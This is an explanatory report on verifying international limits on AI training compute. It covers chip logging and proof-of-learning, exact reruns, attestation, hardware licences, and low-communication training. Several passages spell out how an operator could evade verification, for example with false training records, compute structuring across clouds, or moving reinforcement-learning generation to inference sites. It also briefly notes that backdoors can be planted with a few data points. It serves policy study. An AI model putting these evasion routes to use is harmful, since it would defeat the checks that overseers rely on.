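Power and network readings can indicate that chips are training, but they don't identify the model or the data. Inspectors need that information to verify an agreement that permits some training and forbids the rest. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that the operator keep a record of every training run and the chips store traces of what they did, so that inspectors can compare the two. The scheme adapts proof-of-learning, a 2021 method that lets a developer show that it trained a particular model.

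### Shavit's scheme

During training, each chip's memory holds part of the model's parameters. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the calculation, copies those parameters to the operator's storage and computes a hash of them. The chip either stores the hash or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew it in advance could load fake parameters just before each copy.

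The operator's training record contains the data in the order the model processed them, the run's settings, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model saved at intervals. At first the verifier receives only hashes of this record, which keep its contents private but would reveal any later change.

Inspectors pick chips at random from a registry and either visit them or have them brought to a neutral site. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the operator has to produce a training record that accounts for the hashed parameters.

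The last step takes place on a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides trust and that have no connection to the outside. The operator loads the full record there, and the cluster repeats parts of the training run to test whether the record is genuine. If it is, programs on the same cluster can check the run against the agreement, for example by adding up its compute or searching the data for forbidden material. The verifier sees the results of these checks but not the record.

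### How many chips to inspect

Random sampling works here as it does in the search for missing chips. If 1% of an operator's chips took part in a forbidden run, the chance that 300 random chips include at least one of them is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This assumes that every chip in the run saved at least one hash. In Shavit's calculations a chip saves one every ten days on average, so about 5% of the chips would save none in a month. That lowers the chance of catching the run to 94%.

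The number of inspections depends on the share of chips involved. If an operator has 100,000 chips, 1,000 of them make up 1%. In a stock of ten million, the same 1,000 would be only 0.01%, and inspectors would have to check about 30,000 chips to have a 95% chance of finding one of them.

A hash from early in a forbidden run doesn't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped soon afterwards and stayed within the limit. Shavit therefore calculates the chance of catching runs that reach twice the limit. To catch smaller violations, a verifier can set its own trigger at half the agreed limit, but it then needs about twice as many inspections.

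Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching such a run within 30 days of its end. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. By Epoch AI's figures, the combined speed of the world's chips will exceed that of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, compared with 30 million in Shavit's calculation, which raises the number of inspectors to more than 300. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require ten times as many inspectors.

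These figures cover only chips that run the logging firmware. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use when Shavit wrote, many without the necessary security features. Shavit found no simple way for firmware to distinguish training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling, and so expected some chips would have to be exempt. An operator could use exempt chips for a forbidden training run.

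### Repeating part of a run

Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps while training the largest version of Llama 3 would have left the operator with about 1,000 checkpoints to store. At ten bytes per parameter, each would take up 4 terabytes, for a total of about 4 petabytes. To test the record, the trusted cluster loads a randomly chosen checkpoint, processes the next 1,000 batches of recorded data and compares the result with the following checkpoint. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about a day for each check.

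Repeating a random sample of training segments is likely to expose a largely invented record but could easily miss a small change. Repeating ten of 1,000 segments would use 1% of the original compute. If the operator had invented half of the segments, the sample would have a 99.9% chance of including a false one. If the operator had altered only one segment, the chance would be 1%.

Even an honest training record may not match a rerun exactly, because computers round after every addition and the result depends on the order. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the sum to 100, and adding the other 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip splits long sums into parts that it adds in parallel, and the order varies with the chip,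 the software and the batch size. Over many training steps, the small differences grow.

Proof-of-learning accepts any result that comes close enough to the recorded checkpoint, which gives an operator some room to cheat. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) note in *OPEN-1B* that a few data points, which approximate checks could miss, can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

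A match shows that the recorded data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next. It doesn't show that the operator's chips did nothing else, and only the hashes from the chips connect the record to particular hardware. The operator could also write a false record that ends at the right parameters. In Shavit's simplest example, the operator claims that the parameters on a chip were the random numbers a run starts from, and that no training had taken place. An operator could present one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last ended, so that none exceeds the compute limit.

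Shavit suggests preventing both tricks by requiring every run to start from numbers that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed. The operator could also commit to the data and settings before training, when it does not yet know which parameters the chips will save. Committing to the data in advance is harder in reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data during the run. Researchers had found ways to fool the original proof-of-learning test by 2023, and Shavit left designing a secure replacement as an open problem.

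### Exact repetition

If a repeated run matched the original to the last bit, the verifier would not need to allow for small differences. Inference is now close to being this repeatable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran ordinary inference software on several Nvidia chips and got identical results from repeated runs as long as the chip type, software versions, model, division of work among chips and batch size stayed the same. Of these conditions, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. Results still varied in some routines for compressed models, because parallel additions finish in an unpredictable order.

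Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the AI chips' rounding. In a test on one part of a four-billion-parameter model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. A verifier could therefore check inference without owning any AI chips. Cankaya estimates that checking a useful daily sample would take at least 30 server processors, or nearly 3,000 for a larger sample of very long requests.

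Rounding can help expose hidden work. If an operator secretly adds requests to a batch, the answers to the declared requests may round differently. DeepSeek and others use software that gives the same answer whatever the batch size, which makes it easier to repeat a computation but removes this clue. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose rounding does depend on the batch size.

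Exact repetition is also spreading for commercial reasons. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that users have asked for it and that two popular inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted it. Where it isn't available, a verifier can compare each token with the one a trusted copy of the model would choose using the same random seed. *DiFR* (2025) reports tests in which this method needed at most 300 tokens to distinguish a declared model from a more compressed version almost without error.

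Training is harder to repeat exactly, because the backward pass more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order. The company Gensyn has shown that it can be done on a small scale. Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 48 H100s and fixed the order of every addition. Anyone can repeat any step of the run on a single machine, even an Apple laptop, and check the result against a published hash.

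The method was about five times slower than ordinary software, and nearly seven times slower when it recorded a hash at every step. A fivefold slowdown would stretch a 116-day training run to 19 months. A verifier with the same type of chip as the operator might avoid much of this slowdown, because the results wouldn't have to match across very different machines. Training Open-1B also took only about a ten-thousandth of the compute used for Llama 3.

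In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) report a much lower overhead. Their system records a short fingerprint of the parameters at every step and repeats a random selection of steps during the run. It added at most 19% to the training time of a model with two billion parameters. But its practical version relies on a disguised program on the trainer's own computer, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate that program. That assumption may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, one of the uses they have in mind, but it is a weak basis for a treaty between states.

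Other researchers still prefer approximate checks. *OVIG* (2026) describes a test that compares gradients and tolerates small differences, arguing that exact repetition is hard to combine with software optimised for speed. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), such checks did not yet exist in April 2026 at the scale of the largest training runs.

### Signed statements from the chips

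A verifier could rely on attestation instead of testing the operator's records. In attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity, its state or its work. Nvidia's recent AI chips offer this as part of confidential computing, a mode that hides a customer's data and model from the company that runs the data centre. When the system starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. A verifier elsewhere can then compare the hash with the one for an approved program. If the parties approved a program that could only do inference, an operator could prove that its chips had started that program.

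When Ansari surveyed the field in April 2026, the available accounts described protection for only one AI chip at a time. Protection can now cover several chips at once. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested protected groups of Nvidia B300 chips, which the system allows in sizes of one, two, four or eight. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured training on eight protected B200s and found it 10–13% slower, entirely because the chips must encrypt the data they exchange. Both pairs of researchers work for confidential computing companies, but they used different machines and both found that the calculations themselves hardly slow down.

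Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a larger protected group, a rack of 72 chips from the new Rubin generation. Nvidia says these chips are in full production. Meta's cluster of 83,000 chips would fill more than 1,100 such racks, so a large training run would still need a way to combine statements from many groups. In a June 2026 talk, the Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson presented the company's solution for protecting several servers together. They also listed an unsolved problem that matters for treaties, which is how to tie the separate parts together so that nobody can pass off one machine's statement as another's. Yin and Wang found a related gap in the B300 system, whose signed evidence does not cover the switches that route data between chips or the software that controls them.

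Confidential computing was also designed for a different threat. It protects a customer from a cloud company, and its designers generally don't try to defend against sophisticated physical attacks. Under an agreement between states, the operator would have the chips in its own building for years. According to a RAND report quoted by Ansari, the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

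### Meters and expiring licences

A meter inside each chip could help enforce a limit on compute. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for operations, data transfers and power use. But engineers added them to help find software faults, and the operator can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers them good enough for regulating cooperative companies but too weak to use against a determined opponent.

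Even a perfectly secure meter counts only the operations on its own chip. In a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 25,000 chips, each chip performs about 4 × 10²¹ operations. A chip that spent the same months on inference or small experiments could show the same count. To measure the total compute that went into one model, the meters would have to record which chips worked together and avoid counting the same work twice.

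Adding an expiring licence lets the meter limit a chip's use as well as measure it. Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie in which thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and if the allowance runs out, the block shuts off a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. To renew the allowance, the licensing authority has to sign a random number that the block has just generated, so an old licence can't be reused. Another scheme would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed. States would have to agree on who issues the licences.

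Petrie's blocks need fewer than 40,000 transistors each, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks, but each is vulnerable to a brief change in voltage or a laser pulse, which can make a circuit skip a check. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against such attacks. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), which proposes slowing chips gradually instead of switching them off, describes most enforcement schemes as policy proposals that engineers could not yet build.

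### A guarded processor beside the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would combine signed statements, metering and optional licences in one device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the AI chip in an enclosure with a second chip, called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could examine, encrypt and sign it. The guarantee processors in a cluster could pool their records and issue a joint statement, for example that training a model used less than a certain amount of compute, without giving the exact figure.

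The parties could use the device only for verification, or they could also install rules, such as a ban on training above a certain size without a safety test. To keep the rules current, the guarantee processor could block the AI chip unless the operator installed an update every three months or so. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could also disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that rival states can inspect it.

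Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much this inspection would slow the AI chip. Traffic is especially heavy between chips in the same server. Petrie and colleagues also allow for several chips in one enclosure. If the enclosure held a whole server, the guarantee processor would have to handle only the much slower links between servers.

The device also cannot determine how people will use the results. A search for flaws in software involves the same calculations whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them.

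Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) is feasible, but they expect a high standard of physical security to take several years. An early version could use the network card of an existing server as the guarantee processor and rely on locks, seals and cameras for protection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a range of designs, from new chips to changes in the firmware or software of existing ones. According to Ansari, flexHEGs still had no working prototype in April 2026.

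### Readiness and substitutes

The 20 mechanisms that Ansari assessed fall into four grades of readiness, with some in more than one grade because they come in simpler and more demanding versions. These are the main examples:

| Grade | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Physical inspection, power monitoring, cloud companies' records, export controls |
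| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location by timed replies, attestation for commercial use |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Operation meters, proof of training, flexHEGs, off-switches, attestation that can withstand states |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs, chips with built-in networking limits |

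Most of the mechanisms best suited to a treaty are in the two lower grades. Of the six mechanisms whose main purpose is verification, only physical inspection is ready to use. Ansari named the single-chip limit as the central weakness of Nvidia's attestation, so protected racks are real progress, but they do not change the grade for use against states because that grade depends on resistance to physical attack.

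These low grades matter less if a verifier doesn't need new chips. Baker and colleagues describe six separate ways to verify an agreement, and only one depends on features inside the chips. Two use network taps or sensors, and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. In the version with sensors, a trusted cluster reruns samples of the declared work, and the verifier checks that the total declared work matches the amount implied by the power readings.

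This avoids trusting the operator's chips, but it still needs a way to repeat the work that a cheating operator can't fool, which Baker and colleagues list as unsolved. An operator could also hide some work from power readings, even when the verifier repeats the declared work. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the sensors, the taps and the checks inside chips until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

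### Tampering that inspectors can see

Nobody can promise tamper-proof hardware, because a state has laboratories that can cut into a chip and rewire its circuits with a beam of ions. The tamper-evident hardware that Ansari prefers can still be enough for a treaty, because such attacks are slow and the state has to repeat them on every chip it wants to free from monitoring. A state with 100,000 chips would have to alter 1,000 of them to use that many for a forbidden run. Shavit adds that most hardware attacks leave damage that would be nearly impossible to hide from an inspector. If inspectors always recognised the damage, inspecting 300 chips at random would give them a 95% chance of exposing the scheme, or 78% if they recognised it only half the time.

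Some attacks may leave no damage to find. A skilled attacker can sometimes work out a chip's secret key by measuring its power use or radio emissions, and then forge its signature. Ansari considers sabotage in production the more serious threat from states. A backdoor added during design or manufacturing would be in every chip of a production run, so comparing the chips with one another would not reveal it. Inspectors would have to compare a sample chip's circuits with the published design, and Baker and colleagues say that doing this reliably is still an unsolved problem.

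## Training that needs less networking or less compute

Chip monitoring works best when a forbidden training run needs thousands of chips on fast links, and when dangerous abilities take a large and stable amount of compute. Neither condition is guaranteed to hold, because researchers have trained sizeable models over ordinary internet connections, and each year developers need less compute to reach a given ability.

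### Link speed in US law

Large-scale training needs much faster links between chips than most other computing, so US rules have used link speed to identify the chips and clusters that matter. In October 2022, the export-control agency BIS restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded both a limit on arithmetic speed and a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on links to other chips. Nvidia's H100 exceeded both, so the company made a version for the Chinese market, the H800, which did AI arithmetic just as fast but moved data within a server at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. Nvidia could sell the H800 there because it was under the link-speed limit.

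DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of these chips. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company reported 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training, or about 54 days. Each chip therefore did useful work at roughly 35% of its top 16-bit speed, compared with 38–43% for the unrestricted H100s that Meta used for Llama 3. This comparison slightly overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because the company did much of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format.

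DeepSeek had to design around the slower links. It avoided tensor parallelism, which puts the heaviest load on the links inside a server, and it set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication. But the export rule had left the H800 with more than two-fifths of the H100's link speed inside the server, and it had not slowed the links between servers. The case shows that a skilled team can work around a mild limit, but it is much weaker evidence that a team could work around a limit a hundred times stricter.

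The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed test a year after introducing it. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) instead uses a score called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number. The H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, and the main limit is 4,800. Link speed doesn't affect the score, so slowing a chip's links no longer exempts it from the controls. In a summary of the changes, BIS says it also limited performance density, which is performance relative to the chip's area, to prevent future workarounds. BIS said it revised the rule because chips below the 2022 limits "were still useful for training advanced AI", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily.

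According to Ansari, the now-revoked 2023 executive order on AI covered clusters that had both a capacity of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, and networking above 100 gigabits a second. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the networking threshold at 300 gigabits, the figure in BIS's later proposal for applying the order. Under either threshold, an operator with 150,000 H100s could have avoided the definition by splitting them into two equal clusters joined by a slower connection.

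### Capping the links

In the 2023 export rule, regulators also asked for comments on a much stricter control based on link speed, later known as the fixed set. Exporters could sell otherwise restricted chips if they came in a closed group of, for example, up to 256. The chips would have fast links to each other, but traffic into the group, out of it, or both would be limited to 1 gigabyte a second. Each chip would hold a secret key in tamper-proof hardware and use it to prove to the others that it belonged to the group.

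A set of 256 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 16 weeks, but would need 31 years for 10²⁶ FLOP. Joining several sets would not help with conventional training, because each set would have to send out its gradients after every step. One set could hold two copies of Llama 3, and their combined gradients would be about 1.6 terabytes. Sending them at 1 gigabyte a second would take 27 minutes, while a training step took Meta six seconds.

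The same limit would barely affect inference. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each chip outputs 2,000 tokens a second, so 256 chips would produce about 2 megabytes of text a second, a five-hundredth of what the limit allows. Bandwidth limits therefore appeal to people who want to permit the use of AI models while stopping the training of new ones.

Nobody has yet made a chip with such a limit built in. Ansari expects that limits on a data centre's external network equipment could come sooner, but finds no published analysis of which bandwidth limit would block the largest training runs without also blocking legitimate scientific computing.

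MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes that states declare and monitor every cluster with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, if the links between their servers added up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they worked together on a task over any connection. The treaty's technical body could also order slower links between chips in declared data centres, so that the chips could run finished models but not train new ones.

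The rule about working together closes the gap in the American definition in principle, because it also covers groups of chips connected by slow links. But to enforce it, a verifier has to detect that chips in separate buildings are working on the same model.

### Training with rare exchanges

In conventional training, every copy of the model exchanges gradients after every step. Low-communication methods let each group of chips work alone for longer. All the groups start from identical copies of the model, and each takes perhaps 100 steps on its own share of the text. The difference between a group's new parameters and its starting ones is a single update that covers all 100 steps. The groups compress their updates, exchange them, and apply the average to the shared starting point. They then all have the same model again and begin the next round.

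If groups of chips exchange updates once every 100 training steps instead of after every step, network traffic falls a hundredfold, and compressing the updates reduces it much further. Compression makes each update slightly inaccurate, so a group can record what it left out and add it to the next update.

The main drawback is that the copies of the model drift apart while the groups of chips train separately. Rahman compares training to walking downhill in search of the lowest point. If two copies descend into parallel valleys, their average may sit on the hill between them. The loss in performance grows with the number of groups and the time between exchanges, but experiments suggest that it shrinks as models get larger.

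Researchers at Google DeepMind adapted this approach to language models in 2023 with DiLoCo. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, exchanges one part of the model at a time while the chips keep training, so they spend little time waiting. Decoupled DiLoCo, from 2026, lets the groups train at different speeds. It combines updates as soon as enough groups have sent theirs, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. A run can therefore mix different types of chip and continue when some fail.

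Small companies have applied these ideas over the public internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that contributors on several continents trained together, exchanging updates only once every 38 minutes. The largest published run of this kind is Covenant-72B (2026), with 72.7 billion parameters. According to Rahman, it compressed its updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and its chips spent 94.5% of their time calculating. The resulting model matched Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 model from 2023 after training on substantially less text.

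Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the strictest limit in current proposals, a twentieth of the European Union's threshold and a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. It is hard to tell whether the gap with leading developers is closing. INTELLECT-1 was trained on a trillion tokens, which works out at 6 × 10²² FLOP, so the record for this kind of training grew about eightfold in the roughly 16 months between the two models. At fivefold growth a year, leading developers' runs would have grown by about as much.

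Leading developers have their own reasons to train across several sites, since few places can supply enough power for the largest clusters. Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google used multiple data centres for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5. These companies can pay for very fast fibre between sites, so these cases are not evidence that slow links would suffice for models of that size.

In a simulation, Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, found that sites too small for any proposed registration rule could jointly exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold, though at a higher cost than a single cluster. The simulation extrapolates far beyond the published experiments it is based on, which used at most 16 groups and models of up to 16 billion parameters, and Rahman considers the exact results above 10²⁶ FLOP very uncertain. The finding is more reliable for the lowest thresholds, since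 training Covenant-72B already took about half of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Low-communication training also makes a fixed set much less effective. Suppose each set of 256 chips took 100 steps alone, about ten minutes' work in the Llama 3 example, and then compressed its update as much as Covenant-72B did. It would have 11 gigabytes to send, which takes 11 seconds at 1 gigabyte a second. A limit of 10 megabytes a second, five times what inference would need for text, would raise this to about 18 minutes. Operators could exchange updates less often, but would lose some efficiency to drift. A tight limit at a declared site can therefore slow hidden training, but a verifier can no longer count on it to prevent training.

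### Countermeasures

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against states, and by how much they would burden everyone else:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
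| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Neither capping internet speeds nor monitoring internet traffic would work against small training sites. A small site can look like any other customer, so a cap would have to slow ordinary customers' connections far below their present speed. Monitoring would reveal only encrypted data in amounts that a household might use, and operators can vary when they send it. These problems don't arise with the cables of a declared data centre, where inspectors can install their own equipment.

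A registry does not depend on how the chips are connected. Training across many sites wastes some compute, so an evader needs more chips in total and has to keep more of them out of the registry. Chips sold before the registry began are the weak point, and methods like Decoupled DiLoCo make them more useful by letting an operator combine them with newer chips in the same run.

Memory limits work because each group normally has to hold a complete copy of the model. If the model does not fit, the operator must train a smaller one or split it between sites, which requires sending much more data over the slow links. Rahman points out that a rule based only on computing speed would miss clusters with unusually large memories. A limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s, would force an evader to use about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and would raise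 the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by roughly half. MIRI's draft sets the same limit.

More sites also need more staff, so whistleblower programmes have more people to reach. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would reward people who report illegal chip exports, and Rahman suggests a similar programme for unauthorised training. One country's programme cannot easily reach another state's employees, which is why these programmes have a low rating against states.

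Inspectors who find one site may find evidence that leads them to the rest. But the newer methods tolerate the loss of a group, so shutting down a single site might not stop the run. Rahman recommends coordinating inspections across the suspected network. Inspectors also need a reason to suspect a site, and satellite images will rarely provide one for sites this small.

A private company may not need its own sites. It could rent chips from several cloud companies so that each sees only a small job. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to stay below reporting limits. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which the 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP used to train BLOOM, a language model from 2022, could be made to look like 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Cloud companies could detect this more easily if they shared information about their customers. Kryś and colleagues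 judged in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with the risk.

### Less compute for the same ability

Verification also has to account for the falling amount of compute needed to reach a given ability. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning and from longer reasoning at inference. It is also an average, and some gains come in sudden jumps. In the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for a 7.2-fold reduction by itself, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

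If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a limit on training compute has to fall tenfold about every two years to keep the same ability out of reach. An agreement might slow these gains by restricting research on algorithms, as MIRI's draft would. Rahman assumes that efficiency would then improve by 50% a year, so a tenfold reduction would take between five and six years. The 50% figure is a guess about how well governments could restrain research, and it comes from correspondence with the people who wrote the draft.

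Developers can also build on others' work through distillation, in which they train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model acquires much of the larger one's ability with far less compute. Ansari describes a loophole in which a company trains a large "teacher" above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a distilled model that stays below. A rule that applies to every training run, whether or not the developer releases the result, would cover the teacher, but not teachers that existed before the rule.

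Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, raises the same difficulty. It typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and Ansari reports that it is too widespread for regulators to track. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of which anyone can download. Their draft therefore caps further training of existing models at a lower level, 10²³ FLOP. This cap would allow the low-compute adjustments that most users make, including some that remove a model's safety training.

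More compute at inference can also substitute for training. A model often gives better answers if it reasons at length first, or if it produces many answers and selects the best. None of this counts towards a training threshold. Rahman notes that over a model's lifetime, inference usually takes between a tenth and ten times as much compute as training, so developers already balance one against the other. A developer limited to a smaller model could use more compute per answer. Running such a model for millions of users would take a large stock of chips, which a registry would show, but a laboratory with a few important questions could manage with far fewer.

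### Reinforcement learning as a disguise

Reinforcement learning is harder to separate from inference than any other training method, because the model generates its attempts at a task through inference. By the usual estimate, generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes about 6. Generation therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the operations if the developer trains the model once on every attempt, and more than three-quarters if only one attempt in ten is worth training on.

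An operator could move all of that generation to a data centre declared for inference. The chips there would be running inference, as permitted, so a power monitor trained to recognise text generation would register nothing unusual. They would send back only text, which would fit within even a strict bandwidth limit. The learning itself could happen on a much smaller cluster elsewhere.

The arrangement leaves one trace, which is that the operator has to keep sending new parameters to the inference site, because reinforcement learning works best when the attempts come from a recent version of the model. For a model the size of Llama 3, that is about 810 gigabytes each time without compression. A verifier that had registered the declared model and re-ran a sample of its answers could notice that the answers no longer matched, and would then ask why the model kept changing. Tests like DiFR are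 designed for such comparisons. An agreement also has to specify whether the operations spent on generation count towards the threshold. Ansari warns that ambiguous rules for counting compute create loopholes, and counting generation or leaving it out could change a run's total by a factor of four.

### Leaders with more chips

Kryś and colleagues reply that compute will remain important. Low-communication training lets developers arrange their chips differently but does not reduce the number they need. The largest companies can adopt any useful method that a smaller rival invents, and they can better afford the fast memory that makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the companies with the most chips to stay ahead and export controls to remain valuable.

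As long as the leading developers keep growing, a verifier that watches the few largest clusters will see the most capable models in training. If better algorithms cut the compute everyone needs to a third, a company with a thousand times more chips than its rival still has a thousandfold advantage. A cap on training removes this protection, because the leaders stop at the limit while better methods continue to reduce the compute a violator needs. If that requirement fell threefold each year, a violator with a thousandth of the compute behind today's largest models could match them after a little over six years, assuming the gains applied equally to small runs.

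### Checks under a falling threshold

As the limit is lowered, the first checks to fail are those that depend on the size of a site. Satellites have trouble detecting data centres below about 10 megawatts, and low-communication training lets an operator spread a large run across sites smaller than that. Measuring the power supply of a whole declared site may also become less reliable. This method relies on the dips in power use when thousands of chips pause together. Groups of chips that rarely exchange updates can pause at different times, so their dips would partly cancel out in the site's total.

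Sensors on individual chips should remain more effective, because each chip still updates its parameters after every local step, which causes the brief dip in power that Gargiulo and Kulp measured. The verifier can also still randomly inspect chips that store traces of their work, but the number of inspections needed rises in proportion as the limit falls. Both methods cover only chips that the verifier knows about.

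A registry stays useful longest because it covers chips regardless of their network or the size of the training run. As the limit falls, the registry must become more complete, and the largest cluster an operator may keep unregistered must shrink. If MIRI's limit of 16 H100s fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach a single H100 in two and a half years. At the slower rate Rahman assumes, this would take about seven years. After that, the rule would begin to cover ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

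## Inspection without exposing state secrets

As a limit on training falls, inspectors have to account for smaller clusters in more kinds of building, including some that a government doesn't want foreigners to enter. A state may turn inspectors away even if it has complied with the agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to limiting weapons is that monitoring open enough to prove compliance may also show a rival how to defeat the inspected state.

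### Too little access and too much

Coe and Vaynman model two states. One could secretly build new weapons, and the other would respond with an attack, sanctions or weapons of its own. Both would be better off with a deal in which the first state does not arm and the second makes concessions in return. Such a deal can deter secret cheating if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period's effort to arm succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value the deal saves the two states, G is how much better off the cheater is with the weapons than if it is caught, and k is the cost of the effort. δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

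Suppose λ is 10%, S is 10, k is 1 and G is 50, in arbitrary units. Monitoring then has to detect about one effort in three. If the weapon is twice as valuable, so G is 100, monitoring has to detect nearly nine in ten. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

The security requirement also sets a maximum on how much monitoring a state can accept. Inspectors who visit a base may learn how to attack it, and the more they learn, the more their own government could gain by breaking the deal. If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the states could always reach a deal, however tempting cheating was, because they could keep adding inspectors until cheating was hopeless. When deterring cheating takes more access than the inspected state can safely give, no deal is possible, even though both states would prefer one.

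Coe and Vaynman's most striking example is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Nearly all the obstruction was at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal safety, such as his palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible both for hiding weapons programmes and for protecting him. He had good reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman cite research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for a common alternative explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he had such weapons.

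Baker and colleagues consider whether AI agreements should presume that an uncooperative state is in breach. This would discourage stalling, but Iraq is a warning against it, because there the presumption would have led to the wrong conclusion about the weapons.

### What a data centre gives away

Inspection conflicts most with secrecy where the restricted activity shares a building with other secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies this to AI using a comparison from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023). Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, in a factory full of unrelated trade secrets. An AI cluster is as visible as a silo, but like a fermenter it has many uses. In a single week, the same chips might serve chatbot customers, a company's experiments, intelligence analysts and the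 armed forces.

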